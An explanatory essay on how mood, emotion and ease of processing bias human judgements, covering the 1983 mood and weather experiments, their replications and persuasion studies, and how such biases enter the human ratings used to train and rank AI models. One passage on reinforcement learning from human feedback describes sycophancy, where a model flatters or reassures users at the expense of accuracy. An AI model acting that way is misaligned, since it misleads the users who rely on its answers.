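# How feelings and ease of processing bias human judgements of information, and how these biases enter the evaluation of AI

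## What the two biases are and where human ratings of AI come from

People judge information partly by how they feel and partly by how easily they take it in, so their judgements can change even when the quality of the information does not. Validation bias is a shift in an evaluation caused by the judge's feelings rather than the merit of the content. Processing bias is a shift caused by how easily the judge perceives, understands or recalls the content. Psychologists have documented such shifts in judgements of happiness, risk, truth and beauty. They matter for artificial intelligence because developers train and rank AI systems partly on people's judgements of their outputs.

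Suppose someone has 2,000 dollars in a savings account that pays 4% a year, owes 2,000 dollars on a credit card that charges 24%, and asks a chatbot whether to leave the savings alone. The chatbot gives two answers. Both recommend paying off most of the card and keeping a small reserve, because over a year the debt costs about 480 dollars while the savings earn about 80. Answer A begins by congratulating the person on having saved anything, then gives the advice in four short sentences. Answer B begins with "No" and gives the same advice in one long paragraph, with nested brackets and the phrase "negative carry". An annotator, someone a developer pays or asks to label data or rate AI outputs, is asked which answer is more accurate and picks A.

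The two answers are equally accurate, so something other than accuracy led the annotator to choose A. The congratulation is pleasant to read, even for an annotator who has no credit card, and that pleasure may have influenced the choice. The short sentences are also easier to follow, which may have influenced it too. To find out which of these happened, a researcher would have to write two more versions, a warm one in a dense paragraph and a curt one in short sentences, and compare the ratings of all four.

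### Affect

Affect is the general word for feeling. *The Arithmetic of Emotion* (Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues, 2016) defines it as a quality of goodness or badness experienced as a feeling state, with or without consciousness. Psychologists describe affect mainly by valence (how pleasant it is) and arousal (how activated the person is). Contentment and elation are both pleasant, but elation involves more arousal. A mood is mild, lasts for some time and need not be about anything, whereas an emotion is more intense and is about something. Schwarz (2010) notes in *Feelings-as-Information Theory* that people say they are angry "about" something but "in" a bad mood.

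Affect also differs by source. Västfjäll and colleagues imagine a person eating ice cream in a park on a warm day when a charity worker shows them a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old who faces starvation. The person's feelings on seeing Rokia are integral affect, because they are caused by what the person is judging. The good mood from the sunshine is incidental affect, because its cause has nothing to do with Rokia or the charity. The person experiences both as one overall feeling when deciding whether to give.

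In the credit card example, the annotator's pleasure at the congratulation is an integral feeling, and their mood that morning is an incidental one. When an annotator scores one answer at a time, a good mood can raise every score given that day. When the annotator compares two answers side by side, the mood is the same for both, so its effect should largely cancel out unless it changes how carefully the annotator reads. The effect of the congratulation does not cancel out, because only one answer contains it.

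### Processing fluency

Processing fluency is how easily a person perceives, understands or recalls something, whether or not the person notices the ease.

Perceptual fluency is how easily people perceive something through the senses. A road sign in large dark letters on a pale background is easier to read than the same sign in grey on grey. Conceptual fluency is how easily people understand what something means. A recipe is easier to understand when it lists its steps in the order the cook needs them. Retrieval fluency is how easily people recall something from memory. Most people can immediately name two films with a favourite actor, but have to think harder to name a tenth.

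Easy processing is itself mildly pleasant. Schwarz cites physiological measurements as evidence and argues that people can base judgements on this pleasant response. A processing bias can therefore work through a good feeling. The two biases differ in what triggers them. A rating raised by warmer wording shows validation bias, while one raised by a cleaner font shows processing bias, even when the font raises the rating by making the reader feel slightly better.

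### Misattribution

Misattribution happens when people take a feeling or a sense of ease to be about the thing they are judging, when it came from something else. In Schwarz's example, Tom feels good because of the weather, but he is with Susan at the time and concludes that he likes her. People notice their feelings more readily than the source of those feelings, and they tend to assume that what they feel is about whatever they are attending to. Moods are especially easy to misattribute because they aren't about anything in particular.

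The same thing happens with ease of recall. In a 1991 experiment by Schwarz and collaborators, people recalled either a few or many examples of their own assertive behaviour and then rated how assertive they were. Those who recalled many examples rated themselves as less assertive. Finding many examples is hard, and the participants seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that there were few to find. When the experimenters gave participants another explanation for the difficulty, music playing in the background, the pattern reversed and those who recalled many examples rated themselves as more assertive. If an influence disappears once people have another explanation for a feeling, it must have depended on what they took the feeling to mean. Experimenters have used this method ever since to detect misattribution.

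What people conclude from ease also depends on the question they are asked. Schwarz describes a later study in which participants recalled either two or ten details of the Oklahoma City bombing. Among those asked first about the date, people who had the easier task of recalling two details placed the bombing more recently than people who recalled ten. Among those asked first about importance, people who recalled two details reported having found the bombing more important. A pleasant feeling can also lower a rating. Happy readers rated a sad story lower than sad readers did, presumably because a good sad story ought to have made them sad. The wording of a rating question can therefore change how the pleasantness or readability of an AI's answer affects its rating.

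### What psychologists call these effects

"Validation bias" and "processing bias" are not standard terms in psychology. The closest established term for the general idea is feelings-as-information theory, which grew out of a 1983 study of mood and life satisfaction and now covers moods, emotions, bodily sensations and ease of thinking. Psychologists call the effects of ease alone fluency effects. They call an evaluation, such as one of beauty or liking, an aesthetic judgement when it is based on the experience of perceiving the object.

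Another established name is the affect heuristic (a heuristic is a mental shortcut). Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, proposed it to explain why people who see more benefit in a technology also see less risk in it. In the world, risk and benefit tend to rise together, because societies seldom tolerate activities that are both dangerous and useless. Finucane and colleagues suggested that people derive both ratings from a single good or bad feeling about the technology. Slovic and colleagues (2007), in *The affect heuristic*, use the words "treasure" and "hate" to illustrate how quickly such feelings arise.

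Two experiments tested the proposal. In one, 54 psychology students in Australia rated the risks and benefits of 23 items such as cars and chemical plants. About half of the students had 5.2 seconds per item, and the rest had no time limit. If the proposal is right, people in a hurry should rely more on feeling, so their risk and benefit ratings should be more strongly opposed. With two extreme items left out, the average correlation between a person's risk and benefit ratings was −0.45 under time pressure and −0.33 without it (−1 is perfect opposition and 0 is no relation). This difference is in the predicted direction, but it is small and borderline statistically significant.

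In the other, more informative experiment, students in Oregon read short passages about only the risks or only the benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. (The paper reports 213 students, but its four groups add up to 219.) A passage about nuclear power's good safety record lowered the rated risk of nuclear power from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale. It also raised the rated benefit from 5.25 to 6.02, though it gave no information about benefits. But the passages moved the targeted rating in the intended direction in only half of the trials. In that half, the other rating moved as predicted 45% of the time and in the opposite direction 23% of the time.

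Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the Oregon experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. The opposition between risk and benefit held up well, except that telling people a technology had little benefit did not make them think it riskier. The original experiment also did not find this effect for two of its three technologies. Efendic and colleagues point out that neither experiment shows that feeling connects the two ratings. A reader could reason, without relying on feeling, that an industry with a good safety record is probably well run and so probably useful.

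Schwarz has a related objection to treating the affect heuristic as a mechanism of its own. An integral feeling comes from a feature of the object being judged, so an experimenter who changes that feature changes both the feeling and the facts. Tests of feelings-as-information theory therefore use incidental feelings, which can vary while the object stays the same. This problem constantly arises in studies of AI outputs. A flattering answer differs from a blunt one in its wording as well as in the pleasure it gives, and some raters may regard politeness as part of a good answer.

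### Confirmation bias and subjective validation

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for, interpret and remember information in ways that fit what one already believes. It comes from a prior belief, whereas validation bias comes from a feeling. An annotator who overrates an answer on a subject new to them because they are in a good mood shows validation bias but not confirmation bias. A pessimist who too readily accepts a gloomy forecast shows confirmation bias without taking any pleasure in the forecast. The two biases often occur together because most people enjoy hearing that they are right, so an annotator who favours an answer that agrees with them may be showing either or both.

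Subjective validation has a similar name but means accepting a vague statement as accurate because it seems personally meaningful. *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (Forer, 1949) reports the classic demonstration. Bertram Forer, a clinical psychologist, gave the 39 students in his introductory class a questionnaire about their interests and hopes. A week later he gave each student a typed personality sketch with their name on it. Every sketch contained the same 13 statements, such as "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself," most of which Forer had taken from a newsstand astrology book. The students rated how well the sketch captured their basic characteristics on a scale from 0 to 5, and the ratings averaged 4.3.

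The students mistook statements that fit nearly everybody for discoveries about themselves. Flattery may have contributed, but it wasn't necessary, since 35 of the 39 accepted a statement that they were worried and insecure inside. The most critical student accepted only 5 of the 13 statements and gave the sketch a 2, yet still gave the questionnaire behind it a 4. Forer concluded that asking for an overall evaluation is more likely to mislead than asking about each statement separately, and AI developers very often ask for overall evaluations.

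### When an influence counts as a bias

A feeling or a sense of ease biases a judgement when it moves the judgement without tracking the quality that the judge was supposed to assess. Both parts of the test are necessary, and a simple formula shows how they fit together:

rating = *q* + *b* × *a* + *c* × *f* + *e*

Here *q* is the quality in question, *a* is how pleasant the judge feels, *f* is how easily the judge processes the content, and *e* is random error. If *b* is not zero, two judges will rate content of the same quality differently because they feel different, which is validation bias. If *c* is not zero, there is processing bias. Real judgements may not be a simple sum of these terms, but the formula shows that a researcher has to hold *q* constant to measure either bias.

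Whether a preference counts as a bias depends on what *q* is. A preference for short sentences is a correct response if raters are asked which answer is easier to follow, because ease is then part of *q*, but it is a bias if they are asked which answer is more accurate. Instructions to pick the "better" or "more helpful" answer don't say whether ease counts, so two people can disagree about whether a set of ratings is biased because they disagree about what the raters were supposed to measure.

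Feelings and ease can also carry real information. The psychologist Joseph Forgas wrote that feelings can serve as a cue only through mistaken inference. Schwarz rejects this view because it confuses the theory with the method of the experiments, which use misleading feelings on purpose. Integral feelings, which come from the thing being judged, give a person true information about their own response to it. Tom, for example, would be unwise to ignore how he feels around Susan when deciding whether to spend an evening with her. Ease can be informative too, since a text may be hard to follow because the reader is tired or because the argument is incoherent, and in the second case the difficulty is evidence about the quality of the argument.

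A cue of this kind can be reliable on average and still be wrong in particular cases. When careful writers also tend to be accurate, a rater who trusts clear prose will usually be right. The same rater can be misled by prose that is clear but false, and a language model can write clear, friendly prose about almost anything, whether or not it is true.

### How AI developers use human judgements

The oldest use is labelling. An annotator marks an email as spam or draws a box around a pedestrian in a photograph, and developers train a model to label new material the same way. In many projects a model now proposes the label and the annotator only confirms or corrects it. Labelling tasks usually have a right answer, so a biased label is an error that somebody can, in principle, find.

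Preference judgements rely less on a fixed standard. The annotator reads two outputs for the same request and chooses the better one, or gives a single output an overall score. Developers adopted this method because many things they want from a chatbot, such as a useful explanation or a tactful refusal, can't be checked against an answer key.

People cannot read the millions of outputs that a model produces during training. Developers therefore train a reward model, a second model that predicts which output people will prefer. The usual method gives each output a number, its reward *r*, and assumes that

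probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*A − *r*B))).

Equal rewards give each answer an even chance of being chosen, and a lead of 1 gives A about a 73% chance. Training adjusts the rewards until the predicted probabilities fit the annotators' choices. The procedure does not distinguish between reasons for a choice, so if annotators chose warm answers over equally accurate curt ones, warmth raises the reward just as accuracy does.

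In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer then has the language model write answers, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Some methods skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly on the pairs. Either way, the language model can learn to answer in ways that suit tastes the annotators shared. One example is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with, flatter or reassure the user even when this makes the answer less accurate or the advice worse. Developers also train models on mathematics and programming tasks that a computer can check, where human impressions of the answer don't affect the result.

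Public rankings also use preference judgements. On the site that began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, visitors type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. The operators turn the votes into scores with essentially the formula above, but they score each model rather than each answer. The voters are volunteers who ask their own questions, so they may be more emotionally invested in the answers than an annotator would be.

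### Effect size

Psychologists report the strength of an influence as an effect size, written *d* or *g*. It is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores, which measures their spread; *g* includes a small correction for small samples. If raters in a good mood give an answer 7.0 out of 10 on average, raters in a bad mood give it 6.6, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 2, then *d* is 0.4 / 2 = 0.2. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If scores follow a bell curve, a random member of the higher group outscores a random member of the lower group about 56% of the time when *d* is 0.2, and about 71% of the time when it is 0.8.

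A small bias can still matter in AI data if annotators share it, because only their random errors tend to cancel out. Suppose a friendlier tone wins 56% of votes between equally accurate answers. Out of 10,000 votes, the friendlier answers would win about 5,600. That is 600 more than an even split, while chance alone would typically move the count by about 50. A reward model that fits those votes would score the friendlier answers about 0.24 higher. Collecting more votes would make that estimate more precise but wouldn't reduce the bias.

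## Mood and life satisfaction: the 1983 experiments and their replications

*Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being* (Schwarz and Clore, 1983), the study behind feelings-as-information theory, reported two experiments in which a passing mood changed how satisfied people said they were with their lives. Norbert Schwarz had noticed that his own life looked better on some days than on others, although nothing important had changed. A rainy afternoon is almost no evidence of how a person's life is going, so it is validation bias if they rate their life lower because of the rain.

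### Happy and sad memories in a soundproof room

In the first experiment, the experimenters asked 61 undergraduates to describe a recent happy or sad event in vivid detail, to put them in a good or bad mood. They also needed a false explanation for the mood, so they used a small, dark, soundproofed room in Gerald Clore's basement laboratory, where an earlier researcher had tested the hearing of monkeys. Schwarz and Clore described the procedure twenty years later in *Mood as Information*.

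The students believed they were taking part in a study of memory for sound. The experimenters told some of them that earlier participants had felt "depressed" and "kind of tense" in the room. They told others that the room had made people "elated" and "kind of high", and told a control group nothing about side effects. Everyone listened to three-note piano sequences, then waited 25 minutes for a recognition test. To fill the time, the experimenters asked the students to help with a "Life-Event Inventory" by describing the happy or sad event. They then asked about life satisfaction, presenting the questions as drafts for the same inventory.

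Students who had described a sad event reported less happiness and satisfaction than students who had described a happy one. Sad students who believed the room was depressing did not show this drop. They had another explanation for feeling low, and apparently did not treat the feeling as evidence about their lives. Sad students who believed the room made people elated gave their mood extra weight, presumably because they felt bad despite the room. For students who had described a happy event, what they believed about the room made no difference.

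### Telephone calls on sunny and rainy days

Schwarz and Clore thought this procedure somewhat artificial, so they repeated the test with moods that people already had. An interviewer telephoned University of Illinois students, pretending to call from out of town. The interviewer made the sunny-day calls on the first two sunny spring days after a long grey period, and the rainy-day calls several days into a new spell of low cloud and rain. Eighty-four people took part.

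The interviewer asked some students about their life satisfaction straight away. With others, the interviewer first asked, "By the way, how's the weather down there?" A third group heard that the researchers were interested in how the weather affects mood.

When the interviewer did not mention the weather, students on sunny days rated their life satisfaction 1.7 points higher on a ten-point scale than students on rainy days. Simonsohn (2015), in *Rain & Happiness*, puts the standard deviation of the ratings at about 1.69, so the effect size *d* was about 1. When the interviewer drew attention to the weather, students on rainy days were about as satisfied as students on sunny days, whose ratings hardly depended on whether the interviewer mentioned it. The interviewers did not notice this pattern and remarked only that people are "obviously" happier when it is sunny.

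Both experiments were small. The 84 students were in six groups, or about 14 per group if the split was even, which puts the margin of error around the 1.7-point gap at roughly 1.3 points either way. The data for each kind of weather also came from very few days, so an exam or a party on one of them could have contributed to the gap, though that would not explain why asking students about the weather closed it.

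### How a mood becomes a judgement

Schwarz and Strack (1999), in *Reports of Subjective Well-Being*, describe answers to questions about life satisfaction as judgements that people form on the spot from whatever information is accessible at the time. Hardly anyone reviews their whole life before answering. According to feelings-as-information theory, people can get information quickly by asking themselves a simpler question, "How do I feel about this?" For example, a student who feels low on a rainy day takes the feeling as a reaction to their life, because that is what they are thinking about, and gives a lower rating.

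People can make this misattribution without consciously reasoning about causes, and according to Schwarz and Clore they question it only when something in the situation prompts them to, such as a mention of the weather. The student then realises that the rain may explain their low mood, stops using the mood as evidence about their life, and answers from other things they know. Psychologists call this discounting.

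The weather question is the critical test because a difference between sunny and rainy days alone would fit almost any theory of mood. Asking about the weather changes what students think their feeling is about without changing the rain or their lives, much as the background music did in the assertiveness experiment.

The main rival explanation in 1983 was that moods bring memories of the same tone to mind. On this account, rain makes a student gloomy, the gloom reminds them of a failed exam and a quarrel, and their life looks worse because they are thinking about its worse parts. The idea is still in use, and *The temperature effect on perceived income* offers it as one reason why people might report lower incomes in hot weather. If memories caused the effect, a remark about the weather should do little to change the student's judgement, since they have still failed the exam.

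The soundproof-room experiment is better evidence against the memory account than the weather experiment. Reminding people of the rain might have discredited their gloomy memories along with their gloomy feelings, since Schwarz and Clore themselves accept that people disregard thoughts when they realise that an earlier task prompted them. In the soundproof room, every sad student had just written about a real misfortune, which the room could not have caused and which was clearly relevant to how their life was going. Schwarz and Clore chose this way of producing the mood partly because it favoured the memory account. The misfortune still had little influence on the ratings of students who blamed the room for how they felt.

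Joseph Forgas later combined the two mechanisms in the affect infusion model, which predicts when and how mood will affect judgement. Mood should have little effect on people who retrieve an opinion they already hold or who search for information to support a particular goal. People who take a shortcut may use their mood as information, as Schwarz and Clore describe. Mood should have the largest effect when people have to work out an answer to a complicated or unfamiliar question, because it can then influence what they notice and remember and which associations they form.

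The theories therefore differ on how effort changes the influence of mood. If mood is mainly a shortcut, people should rely on it less when they think harder. Forgas's model implies that thinking harder can give mood more opportunities to affect the judgement. Under either theory, mood should have fairly little effect on an annotator who labels obvious spam, but the predictions differ for an annotator who spends twenty minutes comparing two long essays on an unfamiliar subject.

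People are also more likely to answer from their feelings when a question is broad and offers no obvious standard of comparison. In one experiment that Västfjäll and colleagues review, participants spent time in a pleasant or an unpleasant room, then rated their life as a whole and their housing. Those in the pleasant room were more satisfied with their lives but less satisfied with their housing. A plausible explanation is that the pleasant room improved their mood but also gave them something attractive to compare their own dormitory with.

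Neither 1983 experiment found that attributing a good mood to an irrelevant cause removed its effect on reported life satisfaction. This fits the theory poorly, because sunshine is as irrelevant to the quality of a life as rain is. Schwarz and Clore suggested that most people feel mildly good most of the time, so only a bad mood calls for an explanation. They inferred that sad people would have less attention for other tasks because they were busy explaining their mood. But later experiments found that sad participants examined arguments more closely than happy ones. Schwarz then proposed that a bad mood signals a problem and encourages attention to detail, while a good mood signals that all is well and encourages reliance on general knowledge. He and Clore call this part of their work more controversial than their account of how moods enter judgements.

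### Weather in large surveys

Surveys that record the date and place of each interview let researchers match reported life satisfaction to that day's weather. Feddersen and colleagues did this with about 90,000 observations from an Australian household survey, and Simonsohn describes the effect they found as "basically zero". Lucas and Lawless (2014) found no effect in a sample of a million people in the United States.

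Uri Simonsohn, a behavioural scientist, used the 1983 study as an example in *Small telescopes* (2015), which introduced a method for judging replications. The method tests whether the replication results are consistent with an effect big enough for the original study to have detected. With 14 people per group, the true difference must be about *d* = 1.1 for a study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. An effect of a few hundredths of a standard deviation might exist, but a study of that size could not have provided evidence for it.

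Simonsohn later examined three differences between the surveys and the original study that might matter. One was that Schwarz and Clore had picked days on which they expected the weather to affect mood strongly, whereas the surveys used the whole year. The first sunny day of spring may well feel better than the fifty-third sunny day of summer. But Simonsohn points out that the 1983 difference came mainly from unusually low ratings on the rainy days, which resembled the days just before them. Lucas and Lawless also looked at unseasonable weather and at sunshine that differed from recent days, and found no larger effects.

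The Australian respondents had answered many other questions before they rated their lives, and may already have linked their mood to one of those. Simonsohn replies that the Illinois students had also been awake for hours before the phone call, and had presumably made many judgements about friends and classes. The Australian sample was more varied, but its ratings were no noisier, with a standard deviation of 1.52, slightly below the 1983 figure.

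He also compares the effect with that of major life events. On the same scale, people who married within the past year and people who were widowed differ by about 1.5 points, less than the 1.7-point difference between sunny and rainy days in Illinois. It is hard to believe that a few rainy days matter more to people's view of their lives than whether they are newly married or widowed.

Some surveys have found no effect of weather on life satisfaction, but *How weather conditions affect well-being* reviews a German study by Kämpfer and Mutz in which respondents reported higher life satisfaction on sunny days. Weather may have a small effect under some conditions, but an effect as large as the one reported in 1983 looks very unlikely.

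### What the weather surveys leave open

In a 2013 email to Simonsohn, Schwarz objected that the 1983 study was about the misattribution of mood, not weather or life satisfaction, and that the surveys had not measured mood. In 2016, Schwarz and Clore published a reply, *Evaluating Psychological Research Requires More Than Attention to the N* (N is the number of participants), which discusses the correlation between mood and weather and the intensity of the mood, among other things.

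The objection is sound as a defence of the theory. Rain can lower life satisfaction through mood only if it lowers mood, and on average it seems to lower it only slightly. Yarkoni (2015), in *the mysterious inefficacy of weather*, cites a study of 10 million Facebook users in 100 American cities. On rainy days, positive posts were about 1% less frequent and negative posts about 1% more frequent. Suppose rain lowers mood by 0.05 standard deviations, and a one standard deviation change in mood changes life satisfaction by half a standard deviation. Rain would then lower life satisfaction by only 0.025 standard deviations. A survey could miss an effect that small even though mood strongly influenced the judgement.

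At that rate, the Illinois rain would have had to lower mood by two standard deviations to lower life satisfaction by one. That is a very large change. It seems more likely that the 1983 experiment greatly overestimated the effect, as small studies with striking results often do.

Simonsohn considers the data "overwhelmingly inconsistent" with an effect of current weather on reported life satisfaction, but says this does not imply that the mood-as-information theory is wrong. The surveys also did not vary whether anyone mentioned the weather first, so they did not repeat the part of the experiment meant to reveal the mechanism.

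### Changing the mood directly

A better way to test the theory is to put people in a good or bad mood, check that their mood has changed, and then have them rate their life satisfaction. Yap and colleagues (2017) ran nine studies of mood and life satisfaction and did not find the consistently large effects that the 1983 results suggest.

Experiments with other self-reports have had similar results. In *The Influence of Affective State on Subjective-Report Measurements*, researchers changed the mood of most participants and asked about their working conditions, health and personality. The answers changed little or not at all, even after the researchers accounted for participants whose mood had not responded. A few items did seem sensitive to mood, including job satisfaction, support from colleagues and having "too much to do", but the researchers ran so many tests that some of these may be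 chance results. The pattern is still plausible, because rating job satisfaction requires an evaluation, while many questions about working conditions concern familiar facts.

This evidence bears on a wider dispute about what life satisfaction ratings measure. Schwarz and Strack write that minor events, such as finding a dime, "may profoundly affect" the ratings. A blog post, *A Critical Review of Schwarz and Strack's (1999) "Reports of Subjective Well-Being"*, disputes this. It points out that people's scores on questionnaires with several life satisfaction items correlate above 0.8 with their scores a month later. At that level, passing moods and random error together can account for only about a fifth of the differences between people. The post also cites a meta-analysis in which earlier survey questions had only a small average effect on ratings of well-being.

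Life satisfaction ratings can be stable and still be affected by mood, because people may draw on lasting knowledge of their lives as well as whatever is on their mind at the moment. *What do Subjective Well-Being Judgments Mean* makes this point about context effects in general. Someone with a happy marriage and a secure job will usually give a high rating in good or bad weather, though a bad mood may lower it slightly. In the previous section's formula, *b*, the weight of pleasant feeling in a rating, is probably above zero for life satisfaction but much smaller than the 1983 experiments implied.

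Mood may affect ratings of AI answers more than ratings of life satisfaction, because people know their own lives better than an annotator knows an answer. But the effect may also be smaller, because the annotator can check the answer on the screen. We can't determine from experiments on life satisfaction which of these differences matters more.

### Fear and anger

Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner proposed that an emotion's effect on judgement depends on more than how pleasant it is. In their appraisal-tendency framework, each emotion goes with a particular appraisal, or reading of what a situation means for the person, which also affects other judgements. Fear goes with uncertainty and a lack of control, while anger goes with certainty and a sense of control. A theory based on pleasantness alone predicts that both will make people gloomier about the future, because both are unpleasant.

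*Fear, anger, and risk* (2001) reported that fearful people made pessimistic estimates of risk and cautious choices, while angry people made optimistic estimates and riskier choices. Angry people's estimates were closer to those of happy people than to those of fearful people. The pattern appeared both with emotions people already had and with emotions the experimenters induced.

Lu, Efendic and Feldman (2025), in *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, repeated the first three of the four original studies with 780 Americans recruited online. The project was a registered report, meaning reviewers approved the plan before data collection began. Participants filled in questionnaires about how angry, fearful and happy they generally were. They then estimated their chances of experiencing 23 events, such as a heart attack or a good job offer, compared with other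 people of their age and sex. They also chose between a safe and a risky programme for fighting a pandemic.

The table gives the main results. Each number is how much the judgement differs with one extra point on the emotion scale, with the other two emotions held constant. The scales differ in length, so the signs are more informative than comparisons between columns. An event counts as ambiguous when it is unclear how far people can predict or control it.

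| Judgement | Anger | Fear | Happiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimism, all events | 0.22 | −0.21 | 0.34 |
| Optimism about good events | 0.68 | −0.19 | 0.41 |
| Optimism about avoiding bad events | −0.20 | −0.22 | 0.28 |
| Optimism, ambiguous events | 0.51 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| Optimism, unambiguous events | 0.10 (not significant) | −0.14 | 0.33 |
| Preference for the risky programme | 0.42 | −0.08 (not significant) | 0.14 |

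Overall, anger and fear were related to optimism in opposite directions, and the contrast was strongest for ambiguous events, as Lerner and Keltner had predicted. For bad events, both emotions were related to optimism in the same direction, which fits the simpler theory based on pleasantness. Fear had no detectable relation to the choice between programmes. *Mixed evidence for the Appraisal-Tendency Framework* (Chambers, 2024) gives the verdict of the peer-review platform that handled the report, and "mixed" is a fair description.

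The result for anger also depends on the statistical adjustment. Lu and colleagues found that, without it, angrier people were slightly less optimistic overall, with a correlation of −0.15. Angry people also tend to be fearful and unhappy, and anger is positively related to optimism only after adjusting for these tendencies. The adjustment makes sense for isolating anger, but the adjusted result does not mean that irritable people are typically optimistic.

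Lu and colleagues added hope to the emotions studied. Hope is pleasant but, like fear, involves uncertainty and little control. Hopeful people were more optimistic than fearful people in their estimates for ambiguous events, as one would expect from the pleasantness of hope. If appraisals of uncertainty and control drove the judgements, the two groups should have made similar estimates.

The replication measured lasting dispositions and left out the original study that produced emotions in the laboratory, so none of this shows that becoming angry changes a judgement. Lu and colleagues cite a 2022 meta-analysis of experiments with incidental emotions, in which anger increased people's preference for risky options but fear, sadness and positive emotions had no detectable effect. Matsumoto and Wilson (2022) produced anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness or a neutral state in 307 students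 and then measured their willingness to take risks. Emotion in general raised the scores, and the neutral group scored lowest, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that fear makes people cautious.

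## Emotion and confidence in one's own thoughts: the persuasion experiments

Feelings can affect what people conclude about their lives or their chances of a heart attack. They can also affect how much people trust thoughts they already have. The psychologists Richard Petty and Pablo Briñol built self-validation theory around this idea. It is the one established theory in psychology in which emotions "validate" something, namely a person's own thoughts. A chatbot validates its users in a different, everyday sense, by telling them they are right.

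### Thoughts about thoughts

In *Emotion and persuasion*, Petty and Briñol (2015) distinguish a primary thought, such as "the car is green", from a secondary thought about it, such as "I am certain that the car is green". Two people can have the same primary thought and rely on it to different degrees. According to the theory, people rely on a thought more when it seems true (cognitive validation) or when they feel good about it (affective validation).

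Suppose a resident reads a leaflet in favour of a new bus lane, thinks "that would shorten my journey", and then hears that a friend has had a baby. The resident may take the good feeling from this unrelated news, or the sense of certainty that comes with it, to be about the thought, and so become keener on the bus lane. A neighbour who thought "that would jam the whole street" would become more opposed after the same news. This is misattribution again, except that people attach the feeling to their own thought instead of to the thing they are judging.

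Briñol and Petty (2009), in *Persuasion: Insights from the Self-Validation Hypothesis*, describe the first tests, which they published with Zakary Tormala in 2002. Students read a message about a campus issue, listed their thoughts about it and rated their confidence in those thoughts. The favourability of the thoughts better predicted attitudes to the proposal among students with more confidence. Because this was only a correlation, the researchers also varied confidence. Students read strong or weak arguments for a new exam policy and immediately afterwards recalled times when they had felt either confident or doubtful. Recalling confidence made the strong arguments more persuasive and the weak arguments less persuasive, even though these memories had nothing to do with exams.

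Briñol and Petty reported the same pattern in 2003 for students who nodded or shook their heads while listening to an editorial through headphones. Nodding increased agreement with strong arguments and reduced agreement with weak ones. If nodding were simply a pleasant or agreeable movement, it should have increased agreement with both.

### Happiness and sadness after a message

In *Happiness Versus Sadness as a Determinant of Thought Confidence in Persuasion* (2007), Briñol, Petty and Barden applied the theory to emotion. In one experiment, college students read a message proposing that they be required to carry identification cards on campus. Half received strong arguments, which prompted mostly favourable thoughts, and half received weak arguments, which prompted mostly unfavourable ones. The experimenters asked the students to recall either times when they had been happy or times when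 they had been sad, but only after the students had listed their thoughts about the message. The students then rated their confidence in those thoughts and gave their attitude to the proposal.

Happy students favoured the cards more than sad students did if they had read strong arguments, and less if they had read weak ones. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of mood depends on the strength of the arguments.

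The table uses invented numbers on a nine-point scale to compare this pattern with two others. A strong message moves a reader one point above the midpoint of 5, and a weak one moves them one point below. In the first column of numbers, happiness adds half a point to any rating and sadness subtracts half a point. In the next column, happiness multiplies the influence of the reader's thoughts by 1.5 and sadness by 0.5. In the last column, happy people don't read closely enough for the strength of the arguments to matter.

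| Message and mood | Mood shifts every rating | Mood changes reliance on thoughts | Happy people read less carefully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, happy | 6.5 | 6.5 | 5 |
| Strong, sad | 5.5 | 5.5 | 6 |
| Weak, happy | 4.5 | 3.5 | 5 |
| Weak, sad | 3.5 | 4.5 | 4 |

Happiness could raise ratings generally, or it could make people rely more on their own thoughts. An experiment that used only strong messages could not distinguish these effects, because both would raise the rating. Weak messages are needed because a general shift would raise their ratings, while greater reliance on thoughts would lower them.

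Averaging across the two messages can also hide the effect of mood. When mood changes how much readers rely on their thoughts, happy and sad readers both give an average rating of 5, even though mood has moved every rating by half a point. In the formula for ratings given earlier, *b* would appear to be zero, because the formula has no term for feelings that make a good opinion better and a bad opinion worse.

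Happy readers in this column also separate strong arguments from weak ones more sharply, but this is better judgement only if their first thoughts were sound. According to the theory, happiness should make a reader who has accepted a fluent but false argument more confident in the mistake. The added confidence still counts as validation bias when the first thought was correct, because it comes from the reader's feelings and would occur either way.

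The measure of confidence supports the theory's explanation. Happy students reported more confidence in their thoughts than sad students did, and a statistical analysis indicated that this difference accounted for the effect of mood on attitudes. Such an analysis can't show whether confidence shaped attitudes or the reverse, because a student with a firm attitude may infer that the thoughts behind it are right. But the results were the same whether the researchers asked about confidence before or after attitudes, and the 2002 experiment had manipulated confidence itself. The pattern also appeared when researchers produced the emotions in other ways.

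### Why the order of emotion and message matters

In the identification card experiment, the students had finished thinking about the message before their mood changed. When the mood comes first, it can affect the thinking itself, and the results can be very different.

*Mood and persuasion* reports two experiments with 162 female students who were in a happy or sad mood when they received a message they were inclined to disagree with. Only strong arguments persuaded the sad students. Strong and weak arguments persuaded the happy students equally, unless the experimenters told them to pay attention to the content. This is close to the last column of the table, and almost the reverse of what Briñol and colleagues found when the mood came after the message. Distraction during the message removed the advantage of strong arguments among sad students but made no difference to happy ones, who apparently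 had not been examining the arguments anyway.

Happy people do not always read less carefully. Petty and Briñol describe a 1995 experiment in which the message was uplifting and agreed with what participants already believed. Happy participants then distinguished strong from weak arguments better than sad participants did. One explanation is that happy people want to stay happy, so they avoid close reading when it might spoil their mood.

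An early good mood can also simply raise ratings, as in the first column of numbers. In a 1993 experiment, people saw an advertisement for a pen during either a humorous or a neutral television programme. Some expected to choose a free pen afterwards, which gave them a reason to think about the advertisement, while others expected to choose coffee. The humorous programme made both groups like the pen more. It did this by making thoughts about the pen more favourable in the group expecting a pen, but it didn't change the thoughts of the group expecting coffee.

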